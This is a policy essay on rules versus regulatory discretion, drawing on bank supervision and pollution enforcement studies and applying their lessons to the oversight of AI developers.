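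When outside advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks, the median valuation was 36 percent below the bank's own figure. At that discount, a bank reporting $100 million in assets and $1.76 million in capital owed about $34 million more than its assets were worth. Part of the gap reflects the low prices a quick sale would have fetched in a depressed market. Even so, raising the closing line from 2 percent to 4 percent would have covered only a small part of the gap.

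Congress had also expected banks to decline slowly enough for each tier's measures to work. The inspectors general looked at 108 failed banks that had been through the process and found that 45 had entered only one of the three lower tiers. Twenty of those dropped straight from one of the top two tiers to the lowest. In a sample of 120 failures, the median time from undercapitalisation to failure was 107 days. At that pace, a bank that took the full 45 days to write its recovery plan would have had about two months left to carry it out.

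Other indicators gave earlier warning. GAO tested several on the same crisis, using a baseline chance of about 2.8 percent that a bank would fail within a year. That chance rose to 7.8 percent when the bank's share of bad loans increased by one standard deviation (a common measure of the spread between banks), and to 3.7 percent when the concentration of its lending in a few sectors increased by a similar amount. GAO also combined the indicators in a model and applied it to data from early 2008. Banks that later failed without tripping a capital trigger had an average estimated failure risk of about 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

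A 20 percent risk of failing within a year is a strong warning but a poor reason to close a bank, because four out of five banks with that score should survive. It would be a much better reason to demand a recovery plan. GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers of this kind, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted some change to the system. The FDIC replied that triggers not based on capital seemed more likely to have unintended consequences. In the 1990s regulators tried to build a measure of concentrated lending into the capital rules but gave up because they couldn't make it reliable enough.

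### How regulators used their power to act earlier

Regulators noticed most of the failing banks without a better formula. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before failure. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

Regulators took longer to act on the warning. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action, formal or informal, until the last 180 days before failing. For 28 percent, the first action came in the last 90 days. These shares fell to 22 and 8 percent for later failures, so regulators improved during the crisis.

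Regulators rarely used the discretionary parts of the 1991 law. From January 2006 to March 2010, only the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the four federal bank regulators, moved any bank down a tier for unsafe practices, and it did so twice. It also demanded section 39 repair plans from 21 banks, while the others rarely or never used section 39. Regulators had older powers that they considered faster and more flexible, so this doesn't prove that they were idle. In the inspectors general's sample of banks that became undercapitalised, 86 percent were under a formal order. But reviews of failed banks often concluded that supervisors should have acted sooner.

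Examiners often said that a bank's apparently strong earnings and capital had limited their options. The theory of commitment doesn't cover this drawback of mandatory triggers. A trigger meant to set the latest point for action can give a bank an argument against any earlier action, because the bank can say that it meets every requirement. An AI developer whose model had just passed an official test could make the same argument.

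Some of the delay may have been deliberate. Gallemore (2022), in *Bank financial reporting opacity and regulatory intervention*, studied American commercial banks during the 2007–09 crisis. Banks that were slow to recognise expected loan losses were less likely to face closure or a severe enforcement action. Gallemore found evidence that regulators, who have access to inside information about banks, used the opaque accounts as cover for forbearance rather than being fooled by them. If depositors and politicians can't tell that a bank is in trouble, they don't force the regulator to act. The study shows an association, and Gallemore acknowledges that differences in how lenient regulators were could still explain some of it.

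In 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision went further and helped a bank stay above a capital threshold. It let IndyMac, a large Californian lender, count money received after the end of March as first-quarter capital. IndyMac therefore remained well capitalised on paper and could keep taking brokered deposits without a waiver. It failed that July. The restriction on brokered deposits was mandatory, but the regulator could still avoid triggering it by influencing how capital was measured.

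### Would mandatory closure have helped in the 1980s?

*Bank Examination and Enforcement* applied the 1991 rules to the banks of 1980–92, excluding savings institutions. It estimated that the rules would have closed 343 failed banks earlier, about a fifth of all failures. These banks had stayed open for an average of 174 days beyond the 270 that the later law would have allowed. But the rules might also have closed 143 banks that survived, about 29 percent of those that supervisors left open past the limit.

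Closing the 343 banks on time would have saved about $825 million, or 2 percent of the cost of all bank failures in the period. Nobody knows what needlessly closing the 143 survivors would have cost the public. If it had cost more than $5.8 million per bank on average, or about 7.5 percent of a bank's assets, the total would have exceeded the saving and the mandatory rule would have lost money overall.

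That calculation is probably too harsh on the rule. Many of the 143 banks raised new capital within a year, and they might have done so sooner under a firm deadline. Banks might also have taken fewer risks if they had expected the deadline. Kydland and Prescott's argument implies this benefit, which is the hardest to measure. However, Congress's forbearance programmes covered another 114 banks that the rules would have caught, and 66 of those survived.

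The study also offers evidence against the idea that supervisors failed to act. It looked separately at 127 failed banks under the FDIC that the rules would have closed earlier. In 101 cases the FDIC had already taken formal action, on average 419 days before the rules would have required closure. Weak banks generally cut dividends and slowed growth instead of gambling as many savings institutions did. About three-quarters of the banks that supervisors rated as problems from 1980 to 1994 recovered or merged without FDIC money.

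The FDIC was judging its own record here, and an early order isn't necessarily effective. GAO's 1991 findings suggest that many orders were too weak. The two studies are compatible. Supervisors of commercial banks often acted early but too gently, and they were slowest at the final step of closing a bank. This record supports making closure mandatory more than it supports replacing supervisors' judgement at every earlier step.

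### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 without tripping a capital trigger. It had bought large amounts of long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022 the bonds lost value, but the rules let the bank leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital, so it still counted as well capitalised. Depositors then lost confidence and withdrew about $42 billion on March 9. Regulators closed the bank the next day, so a 90-day deadline would not have helped.

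Supervisors had the power to act much earlier. The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own performance and concluded that its staff had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as the bank grew larger and more complex. When staff did find problems, they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

The Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly blamed policy changes adopted in 2019, which had spared all but the biggest banks from the strictest scrutiny. The broadcaster KQED reports that the review also described a cultural shift towards less assertive supervision. The blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the conclusions about supervisors the review's most interesting but also its "most nebulous". A change of culture is hard to measure, and Michael Barr, who led the review, had succeeded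 the official who oversaw the 2019 changes.

The changes had left the bank with lower capital and liquidity requirements. But Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review as saying that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

A legislature could instead set a deadline for correcting the faults that supervisors find. If a bank left a serious fault uncorrected for six months, for example, the law could automatically stop it from growing. Supervisors would still judge whether there was a serious fault, but they could no longer decide how long to wait. The same rule could apply to an AI developer that had failed to repair a dangerous weakness in a deployed model. The main risk is that supervisors who dislike the automatic consequence would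 stop recording faults as serious, much as a company might stop reporting incidents that count against it.

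## Deciding what to leave to inspectors: the record of pollution enforcement

American banks send their supervisors accounts every quarter, so the supervisors know where to look. Officials at a pollution regulator with thousands of factories to oversee have to use judgement twice, first in choosing which factories to inspect and then in choosing how hard to punish. Economists have studied both choices, and their evidence on inspections includes a randomised experiment, which the banking record lacks.

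### Inspections by lottery

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the experiment, which took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates more than 20,000 plants. The law limits the concentration of pollutants in their smoke and waste water and sets a minimum number of inspections, but the Board had so few staff that it made only about half of the required visits. Indian law relied on criminal penalties and closures rather than a scale of fines. The Board could order a plant to install equipment or post a bond, or shut it down, typically for several weeks.

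The researchers chose 960 small and medium-sized plants in highly polluting industries and randomly assigned half to a treatment group. From 2009 to 2011 the Board had the money to inspect the treatment plants as often as the rules required, but had to assign the extra inspections by lottery. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network that helped run the trial, each of these plants was guaranteed one visit a year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each of the remaining three quarters, or about three visits a year on average. The Board inspected the other 480 plants as it saw fit. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which inspection reports came from which group.

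The lottery produced a lot of activity. Inspections roughly doubled, and inspectors caught many more plants above the legal limits. But they found no more extreme polluters, meaning plants at five or more times the limit, and the Board imposed no more of its costly penalties. After the two years the researchers measured pollution themselves. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) compares the readings with several multiples of the legal limit:

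| Reading below | Share of readings without the treatment | Change from the extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 61.4% | +3.7 percentage points |
| Twice the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 |
| Five times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 |
| Ten times the limit | 97.5% | 0.0 |

Only the first change is statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. Some plants just above the limit moved to just below it, while the dirtiest plants continued as before. Average pollution did not fall measurably.

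Most plants had already installed pollution-control equipment that worked well when they ran it, but they had little reason to pay for running it because the Board kept its serious penalties for the worst offenders. A plant emitting one and a half times the limit could expect to escape punishment even if inspectors came every day. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* compares this to impounding the cars of only one in a hundred speeding drivers, all of them doing 100 miles an hour.

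### Why the Board's own choices worked better

Plants in the treatment group received more inspections, and officials could not choose where the extra ones went. No group received extra inspections chosen by the Board, so the experiment alone can't show which of the two changes mattered. Duflo and colleagues used a model to separate their effects.

The first part of the model estimates what an inspection costs a plant. The Board records every step it takes, and Duflo and colleagues' 2014 working paper of the same title describes almost 10,000 documents exchanged with the sample plants. In one unusually long case described in the supplement, inspectors visited a plant in September 2008 and the Board ordered it to close four months later. The plant installed new equipment, but the Board found this inadequate and ordered a second closure in May. The plant then changed its production process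 and reopened in June. From thousands of cases, the researchers estimated how likely officials were, at each level of pollution, to warn a plant, inspect it again, close it or drop the matter. A plant weighs that risk against the price of new equipment, about $17,000 on average.

The second part describes how the Board allocates its inspections. The Board sees a rough signal of how dirty each plant is and tries to reduce total pollution as much as possible with a limited number of visits. A plant runs its pollution-control equipment if this costs less than the penalties it expects to avoid. In the fitted model, half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those that look dirtiest may receive ten. The Board's choices cut pollution three times as much as a simulated lottery that assigned the same number of inspections.

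This is surprising, because the Board knew very little. After allowing for a plant's region, its audit status and whether it ran its equipment, the model splits the remaining differences in pollution into a part the Board could see and a part it couldn't. The visible part has a standard deviation of 0.111 and the hidden part 0.866, so the Board could see less than 2 percent of the remaining variance. A weak signal was still valuable because a visit to an ordinary plant achieved almost nothing. The supplement's simulations suggest that a regulator with poor information should concentrate its visits on the few plants that look worst, and spread them more widely as its information improves.

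There is also evidence of the officials' judgement outside the model. The researchers never gave the Board their own final pollution readings, yet these readings predicted where inspectors went the following year. Among plants without the extra inspections, those above five times the limit received about 0.67 more visits a year than those that complied (the average was 1.39). The general pattern held after the researchers controlled for the Board's own recent readings. Officials apparently knew things that were not in the laboratory results, perhaps from complaints or walking around the site.

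The threefold figure depends on the assumption that the Board was trying to cut pollution. It also depends on the penalties the Board could impose. If officials had been able to impose a modest fine on every plant above the limit, a random visit would have been worth much more, and the advantage of choosing which plants to visit would probably have shrunk.

A regulator can also choose inspection sites by formula, rather than at random or by an official's judgement. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a study of the US workplace safety agency OSHA, used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. It estimated that sending inspectors to those workplaces would avert 66 percent more injuries at no extra cost. Such a formula needs good records, which Gujarat didn't have. Even with one, some random visits are worth keeping, because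 a regulator that goes only where it expects trouble won't discover the problems it failed to predict.

### Continuous monitors without new penalties

Inspectors in Gujarat judged a plant's whole year from a couple of half-hour samples. The obvious remedy was a device in the chimney that measures particulates all day and sends the readings to the Board. *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan 2023) describes a trial of these monitors in the textile city of Surat between 2014 and 2018. The Board told plants to install them in a random order, so that the researchers could compare plants that installed them early with plants that installed them late.

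At one plant, the monitor showed emissions dropping while inspectors took their sample and rising again afterwards. The Board drew up a schedule of responses to the new data. A plant among the five worst over the past week would get a text message, and one among the five worst over two weeks would get a formal letter. After three weeks there would be a meeting, and after four a site visit, followed by legal action if the plant then failed a manual test.

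The monitors did not measurably reduce pollution. Sudarshan estimates a fall of 19 milligrams per cubic metre of gas, against an average of 185, but the margin of error includes zero. The Board did not apply its schedule consistently. Under Indian law, only a sample taken in person could support a penalty, so a plant could show high readings for weeks and face no legal consequence unless it also failed a test during an inspector's visit.

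### A preset charge for every kilogram

In 2019 the Board tied money to the monitor readings through a market in particulate emissions. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers designed the market with the Board and tested it on 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat. All the plants had to install monitors. A randomly chosen 162 joined the market, and the other 156 stayed under the old limits and inspections.

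The market ran in periods of four to six weeks. The Board capped the total weight of particulates the market plants could emit and issued permits for one kilogram each. It gave away 80 percent of the permits in proportion to the size of each plant's boilers and heaters, and offered the rest at auction. Plants could then trade permits. At the end of a period, any plant without enough permits paid 200 rupees for each missing kilogram, taken from a deposit it had made in advance. Permits sold for 5 to 16 rupees, far less than the penalty. A plant gained nothing by switching off its monitor, because the rules replaced missing readings with a high estimate, which rose with the amount of missing data.

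In the first period, two plants held too few permits to cover their emissions. One had emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456, so it owed 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 kilograms not covered, or 652,000 rupees (roughly $9,000). When it also failed to post its deposit, the Board closed it for two weeks. Almost all plants complied after that.

| | Inspection lottery, 2009–11 | Emissions market, 2019–21 |
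|---|---|---|
| Plants | 960 | 318 |
| How the Board measured pollution | Occasional samples | Continuous monitors |
| What followed a violation | Whatever officials decided | A set fine per kilogram |
| Compliance | Up 3.7 points from 61% | 99% |
| Emissions | No measurable fall | 20–30% lower than in the comparison group |

The two compliance rates measure different things. In the market, a plant complied if it held enough permits, which it could buy, whereas under the old rules it had to keep its smoke below a fixed concentration. The fall in emissions is better evidence, though it partly reflects a cap that turned out to be stricter than the old rules.

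The same regulator ran both schemes, so a change of regulator can't explain the difference. Better measurement was necessary, because charging by the kilogram requires measuring the dust. But the earlier trial showed that it wasn't sufficient, and the comparison plants in the market experiment had monitors too. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the high compliance to the fixed, proportional fines and to the Board's decision to collect them straight away. Their experiment can't fully isolate the effect of the fines, because the market plants got the cap, the trading and the fines together.

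The Board also continued to use judgement. Once monitoring showed that the first cap was too high, the Board lowered it in steps from 280 to 170 tons a month. When the market reopened in late 2020 after a Covid lockdown, many plants were still shut, but under the rule for missing data they were counted as heavy polluters. Thirty-seven of them would have been in violation, so they petitioned the Board, which gave them extra permits. Without this correction, overall compliance would have been 97 percent, and the Board would have fined closed plants for pollution they had not emitted.

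### What happens when fines can't vary

California's water regulators have more freedom over penalties than regulators had in the Surat market. *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (Kang and Silveira, 2021) examines why they punish similar violations so differently. Most of the violations came from wastewater treatment plants. One explanation is that some officials are lenient, lazy or too close to the plants. Another is that the plants differ, since an old plant may have to spend far more than a new one to meet the same limit.

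The researchers used a period when California tightened its enforcement, because each plant's response to the tougher penalties helps to show how costly it found compliance. They put this into a model in which the regulator weighs the harm from a violation, the plant's savings from it and the cost of imposing a penalty. They found that differences in compliance costs explained most of the variation in penalties, and differences in regulators' preferences explained less.

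It can make sense to vary a fine from plant to plant. Suppose plant A could prevent a violation for $10,000 and plant B for $40,000. A $12,000 fine is enough to deter A, but B needs one of $45,000. If the law sets a single fine of $12,000, B will keep violating. With a single fine of $45,000, both plants will take care, but A will still have an occasional accident, and the agency will then have to defend fining it $45,000 when $12,000 would have been enough.

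In their main simulation, Kang and Silveira remove regulators' ability to adjust penalties to each plant. They find that enforcement would cost more and some plants would comply less. In an earlier draft (Kang and Silveira 2018), they reported that violations would become more frequent on average and more unequal between plants.

This result conflicts with consistency, one of the four tests of an enforcement decision. Plant B pays nearly four times as much as plant A for the same violation, and its managers could reasonably call that unfair. Tailoring also gives companies a reason to misreport their costs. The study shows that Californian officials mostly used their freedom well, but officials elsewhere might not.

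A permit market can account for differences in plants' costs without an official having to judge them. In Surat, plants where cutting emissions was expensive bought permits from plants where it was cheaper. Greenstone and colleagues used 8,433 bids to estimate each plant's costs and concluded that trading lowered the running cost of pollution control by 11 percent for the same total emissions. This works when a kilogram of dust does about as much damage whichever plant emits it.

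### Escalating penalties for repeat violators

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats a plant more severely the longer its violations continue. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and much larger fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this escalation achieves.

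The researchers modelled a plant that decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control or put it off, knowing that further violations will move it into a worse category. They used plants' actual investment decisions to infer how much weight plants give to the expense of investing, to fines and to being a high priority violator, and let these weights differ between plants. They then removed escalation from the model, so that a plant's history no longer affected its treatment. If total fines stayed the same, the damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent. To keep the damage at its actual level, fines would have to rise by 519 percent.

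A made-up example shows where such a large gain can come from. Suppose that 100 plants each have a fault that causes a violation every quarter and costs $25,000 to repair. With a flat fine of $10,000, a plant that does nothing for a year pays $40,000. With a fine of $1,000 for the first violation and $13,000 for each later one, it also pays $40,000. Either schedule would lead every plant to repair the fault after its first violation. By then, the 100 plants would have paid $1 million in total under the flat fine, but only $100,000 under the escalating one. A careful plant that has one accident also pays less under the escalating fine.

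The finding is about using a plant's record, so it does not in itself support discretion. A rule can also use a record, as penalty points on a driving licence show. The EPA has written criteria for naming high priority violators, though officials have to apply them. New York's RAISE Act has a simple form of escalation, raising the maximum penalty from $1 million to $3 million after the first violation. But these are maximums, so a court could still fine a repeat offender less than a first-time one.

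### Two automatic penalties

The US Acid Rain Program probably comes closest to a pure fixed trigger. Congress created it in 1990 to reduce sulphur dioxide from power plants. Each plant needed an allowance for every ton it emitted, and continuous monitors measured the emissions. A plant that ended the year without enough allowances owed $2,000 for each excess ton, a figure that rose with inflation. The money was due without any demand from the EPA. The plant also had to give up an equal number of future allowances, so it could not pollute more just by paying the penalty.

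For much of the 1990s an allowance cost between about $100 and $200. With the penalty at more than ten times that price, almost every plant complied, and the EPA rarely had a penalty to collect. Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 10 million in 2005, partly because low-sulphur coal became cheaper.

California took a cruder approach to water pollution. Since 2000 its regional water boards have had to charge at least $3,000 for every serious violation of a discharge limit. For toxic pollutants, "serious" generally means 20 percent or more above the limit. If a permit allows 10 micrograms of copper per litre, a reading of 11.9 is not a serious violation, while readings of 12 and 50 bring the same minimum penalty. Smaller violations also bring that penalty from the fourth within six months. The boards can charge more, but they cannot charge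 less except in a few cases, such as natural disasters.

The minimum stops an official from excusing a serious violation as a favour. But a large plant may find it cheaper to pay $3,000 than to fix the problem, and the legislature left the figure unchanged for more than twenty years while inflation reduced its value. Officials also have to impose the penalty, and in 2008 the state water board began a campaign to clear a backlog of mandatory penalties that the regional boards had never imposed. There was less room for this kind of neglect in the Acid Rain Program, because the debt arose automatically.

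In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) tested how the certainty and size of fines affected violations of water-saving rules in Fresno, California. They randomly assigned households to in-person inspections or to automatic fines based on smart meters, and also varied the size of the fine. The automatic system raised the share of households punished from 0.1 to 14 percent, and violations fell by 17 percent. Larger fines made little difference. However, so many customers complained that the city gave up automatic enforcement. People may accept a strict rule more easily when officials seldom enforce it, so a legislature that automates an old rule should check whether the limit still makes sense when everyone who exceeds it is fined.

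### Applying the pollution record to AI

The argument for letting inspectors choose their targets is strongest where inspections are scarce. Perhaps a dozen companies develop frontier models, and a reasonably funded agency could examine all of them on a fixed timetable. Far more companies build on those models. An agency responsible for thousands of hospitals, lenders and employers using AI would be in much the same position as the Gujarat Board, and it would do better to follow complaints and past violations than to visit everyone equally. It could still choose, say, a tenth of its inspections at random to check whether its suspicions are accurate.

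Surat's first trial is a warning for laws that rely on disclosure. Even if a developer sent a regulator live data on every blocked attack and every unauthorised action by its agents, little might change if officials had no power to act on the data. California's SB 53 requires incident reports but gives the state no power to restrict the model. A legislature that wants automatic reporting to affect companies' behaviour should decide the consequences of a bad reading at the same time, and make the reading valid as evidence.

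A charge per unit suits only a few AI violations. It needs a quantity that somebody can count reliably and that grows with the harm, as tons of sulphur dioxide do. Days of delay in reporting an incident would qualify. New York and Illinois already have something close to this, a $1,000 daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement, although it isn't automatic. Dangerous answers from a chatbot are much harder to price. One set of working instructions for a nerve agent could do more harm than a million wrong answers about tax, so a fixed charge per bad answer would be far too low for the nerve agent instructions and too high for the tax errors.

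For the same reason, AI companies could hardly trade permits for dangerous behaviour as the Surat factories traded permits for dust. Officials or the law itself would have to allow for differences in compliance costs. A start-up with one product may need six months to rebuild a safeguard that a large developer could replace in a week. An official who knows this can give the two companies different deadlines and restrict the start-up's product in the meantime. If the product is too dangerous to leave in use, though, the start-up's higher costs may justify changing the fine or the repair plan, but not the decision to suspend.

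## Guarding judgement against inconsistency and capture

Relying on judgement risks inconsistency and capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Two honest officials may disagree about how long a struggling start-up needs to repair its product, and an official who can give the start-up six months can do the same for a company with friends in government. Outsiders find both problems hard to detect, because a lenient decision may simply mean that the company deserved leniency. American bank supervision offers an unusually good way to tell whether leniency was deserved.

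### Two supervisors for the same bank

A state-chartered bank answers to its state's supervisor and to a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Since the mid-1990s the two have taken turns examining most of these banks, every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. After each examination, state and federal examiners use the same scale to rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble), overall and on six components, including capital, management and earnings.

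Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used these turns to compare the leniency of state and federal supervisors between 1996 and 2010. Both supervisors examine the same bank on a fixed schedule. This avoids the bias in comparing banks that chose different supervisors, since a weak bank may seek out a lenient one. A bank's bad years are as likely to fall in the state's turn as in the federal one, so over many banks any lasting gap in the ratings must come from the supervisors.

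Federal supervisors made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. Federal and state ratings differed most on the management component, which depends most on the examiner's opinion. The true difference may be larger than these figures show, because some banks began to adjust their accounts in the six months before a federal visit.

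Several results suggest that the state supervisors were too lenient, rather than the federal supervisors too harsh. Federal ratings were harsher than state ratings by a wider margin in states where more banks failed. When the margin for a particular bank was one standard deviation wider, that bank was 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank" later. This second result is a little circular, since a problem bank is one that supervisors rate 4 or 5, but the failures don't depend on anybody's rating. Lending grew no more slowly under federal supervision, despite the tougher ratings. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these associations don't prove that leniency caused the failures.

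### Evidence that does not fit simple capture

The local economy best explained why state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one standard deviation, the gap between federal and state ratings grew by about half. State supervisors seem to have been protecting local jobs and lending, and they were most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were less lenient.

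Agarwal and colleagues used state examiners' online CVs to calculate what share had moved on to jobs in finance, and found less leniency where that share was higher. This is the opposite of what we would expect if officials went easy on firms that might later hire them, a popular theory of capture known as the "revolving door". The researchers' explanation is that banks hire capable examiners, who also find more problems.

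An early draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) listed capture among the explanations for the differences between states, but the abstract of the published version reports no support for it. The evidence is still rather crude, because a CV shows who got an industry job but not who did favours in the hope of one. State supervisors were also especially lenient towards large banks, which pay them higher fees. That fits capture, but large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand. A ban on taking industry jobs might therefore do less for consistency than better training would, and it could make good examiners harder to recruit.

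Politicians can also influence the timing of a decision. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or revoke its licence before an election than after one. This difference remained after they accounted for economic conditions and the state of each bank.

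Liu and Ngo (2014) found a similar pattern in the United States, where bank failure was about 45 percent less likely in the year before an election for state governor. A bank that normally had a 2 percent chance of failing in a year would have about a 1.1 percent chance. The reduction was twice as large where the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature. States generally hold these elections on fixed dates, so the banks' troubles can't have determined the timing. An AI regulator would probably feel the same pressure to delay suspending a popular product a month before an election, and a legal deadline would make delay harder.

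### Capital requirements set one bank at a time

Hill (2012), in *Bank Capital Regulation by Enforcement*, examined what supervisors demand of a bank after rating it. The general rules required a leverage ratio (capital as a share of total assets) of at least 4 percent, but regulators could order an individual bank to hold more. Hill collected 2,350 formal enforcement actions on capital from 1993 to 2010, and 1,718 of them set an individual minimum above the general rules.

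Orders that raised the leverage ratio required 8 percent on average, with a range of 4.5 to 28 percent. For a bank with $100 million in assets, that means between $4.5 million and $28 million of capital. The 28 percent requirement was exceptional, and the next highest was 17 percent.

The outcome varied with the regulator:

| Regulator | Formal capital actions | Share setting an individual minimum | Average leverage ratio required |
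|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | 1,125 | 89% | 8.2% |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | 682 | 81% | 7.8% |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | 260 | 58% | 7.1% |
| Federal Reserve | 283 | 6% | 6.5% |

It also varied with the economy and the size of the bank. Regulators took 55 of these actions in 2007 and 686 in 2010, although banks had been building up risky mortgage investments for years before the crisis. Only two banks received a formal capital action while they were among the 50 largest, and none of the 25 largest ever did. Washington Mutual failed in 2008 without one. The FDIC had argued for months that the bank needed at least $5 billion more capital, but the Office of Thrift Supervision had disagreed.

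Hill had no data on the condition of each bank, so these patterns don't prove unequal treatment. The banks the Federal Reserve supervised may have been healthier, or the Federal Reserve may have set its requirements in confidential capital plans, which Hill thought was the most likely explanation. Large banks may have received private orders instead of public ones. But Hill cites an earlier study of New England banks, which found that regulators were more than twice as likely to act against small banks as large ones before bad loans reached 2 percent of assets.

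Hill concluded that regulators should rely less on individual orders and more on stronger general rules. This makes sense where many banks share the same risk, as they did with mortgages, but less so for a fault found in only one bank, which a general ratio is unlikely to capture.

### The banks' own complaint

Banks also object to supervisors' discretion, mostly because they think supervisors use it too much. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, makes this case in *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024). The paper describes supervision as a secret system in which examiners concentrate on paperwork. A poor management rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and block a merger even if the bank has broken no law, and the bank is not allowed to discuss the rating in public.

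The best evidence for the complaint is Silicon Valley Bank. At the end of 2022, a few months before it failed, supervisors had 31 open findings against it. Thirteen concerned information technology and security, six concerned managing liquidity (having enough cash to pay depositors), and one concerned interest rates. Liquidity and interest rate problems brought the bank down. Counting findings exaggerates the point, since one serious finding can matter more than a dozen small ones. Still, the figures add to the Federal Reserve's own conclusion that its staff had been too slow to insist on repairs, because a long list of minor faults can make it harder to insist on fixing the important ones.

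The agencies changed their approach in 2025. The Federal Reserve dropped "reputational risk" from its examinations in June, and in October the OCC and the FDIC proposed to concentrate on practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The OCC's August 2026 enforcement policy, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters*, applies the same idea. Examiners must normally give a bank a chance to correct a fault before they escalate, and must use the least intervention reasonably necessary. They can still make suggestions about smaller matters, but must make clear that the bank need not act on them.

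The previous policy, from 2023, by contrast presumed extra sanctions, such as limits on growth, for large banks with "persistent weaknesses", according to Federal Financial Analytics' *Enforcement Policy* (2023), a consultancy's summary. A bank met that description if, for example, its overall or management rating had stayed at 3 or worse for more than three years. The 2026 policy has no section on persistent weaknesses. A bank with the same faults could thus expect quite different treatment in 2024 and late 2026, although Congress had not rewritten the OCC's basic enforcement powers. An agency's own guidelines can make its officials consistent with each other, but only a statute is likely to keep them consistent when the agency's leaders change.

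The OCC's test would need changes to suit AI. A model that helps someone make a weapon may not harm its developer's finances, so an AI regulator would have to define material harm as harm to the public.

### Criteria, reasons and penalty grids

Published criteria let a company, a court or a journalist check whether a case qualifies for a given consequence. The 2026 policy lists four grounds on which the OCC may set an individual capital minimum. One is a leverage ratio below 8 percent or a capital rating of 3 or worse. Another is a specific risk that, on objective facts, will soon push the ratio below 8 percent. This ground combines a number with judgement fairly well, because the examiner can act before the ratio falls but has to name the risk. However, the criteria don't bind the OCC tightly, because the policy creates no rights that a bank can enforce and reserves the OCC's power to take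 any legally supportable action at any time.

Written reasons commit an official to an explanation that others can test. Before the OCC sets an individual minimum, it must tell the bank the proposed ratio, the deadline for reaching it and why it is needed, and let the bank reply. If the requirement lasts longer than 18 months, examiners must justify it again and get approval. Writing reasons takes time, but it is the main protection against suspicions of favouritism, which critics have raised about US decisions on AI models. Regulators should also have to record their reasons for leniency, because whoever benefits has little reason to ask for them.

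A penalty grid is a table that gives a normal penalty for each combination of facts. American federal judges have used one since 1987, with 43 levels of seriousness and six categories of criminal record, though it has been only advisory since 2005. In an invented example, an AI regulator might set penalties for late incident reports at $100,000 for a delay of up to three days and $300,000 for a longer one, and double either amount for a repeat. If officials could raise or lower the penalty by up to a quarter with written reasons, the penalty for a first short delay would be between $75,000 and $125,000. New York's act sets only a maximum penalty.

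Grids work best for common violations that differ in only a few ways. They can be too rigid, though. In the Californian water study, plants with higher costs needed higher fines to deter them. Grids also provide little guidance for the first case of its kind, and most serious cases involving frontier AI may be of this sort.

### Rotation, appeal and later disclosure

Rotating examiners stops any one of them from growing too close to a company, and it produces the comparisons that let Agarwal and colleagues measure leniency. But in their study, alternating a strict supervisor with a lenient one apparently weakened supervision overall. Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors generally examined the banks together. Afterwards the federal examiners came only every second time. Compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed, the banks under rotation got better ratings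 and reported fewer bad loans.

An agency should therefore rotate examiners who share the same training and answer to the same managers. It could also pick them at random shortly before each visit, so that a company can't prepare for a strict examiner. An AI regulator overseeing a dozen frontier developers would have too few examinations to measure examiners' leniency as the bank study did. It could instead give the same case file to two teams working separately and compare the penalties they propose.

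An appeal can correct a mistake if someone independent hears it. The Bank Policy Institute complains that banks have to appeal to the same division that made the finding and almost always lose. It also reports that banks fear retaliation, and quotes a saying among supervisors that "examiners have long memories". A low success rate could also mean that the examiners are usually right, and outsiders can't tell which because the process is secret. In July 2025 the FDIC proposed a separate appeals office, which would at least remove the conflict of interest.

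Appeals protect companies much better than they protect the public, because no company appeals against a decision that was too generous. If appeals are the only check, an official who wants to avoid disputes will tend to be lenient. A regulator can counter this by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of the cases in which officials decided not to act.

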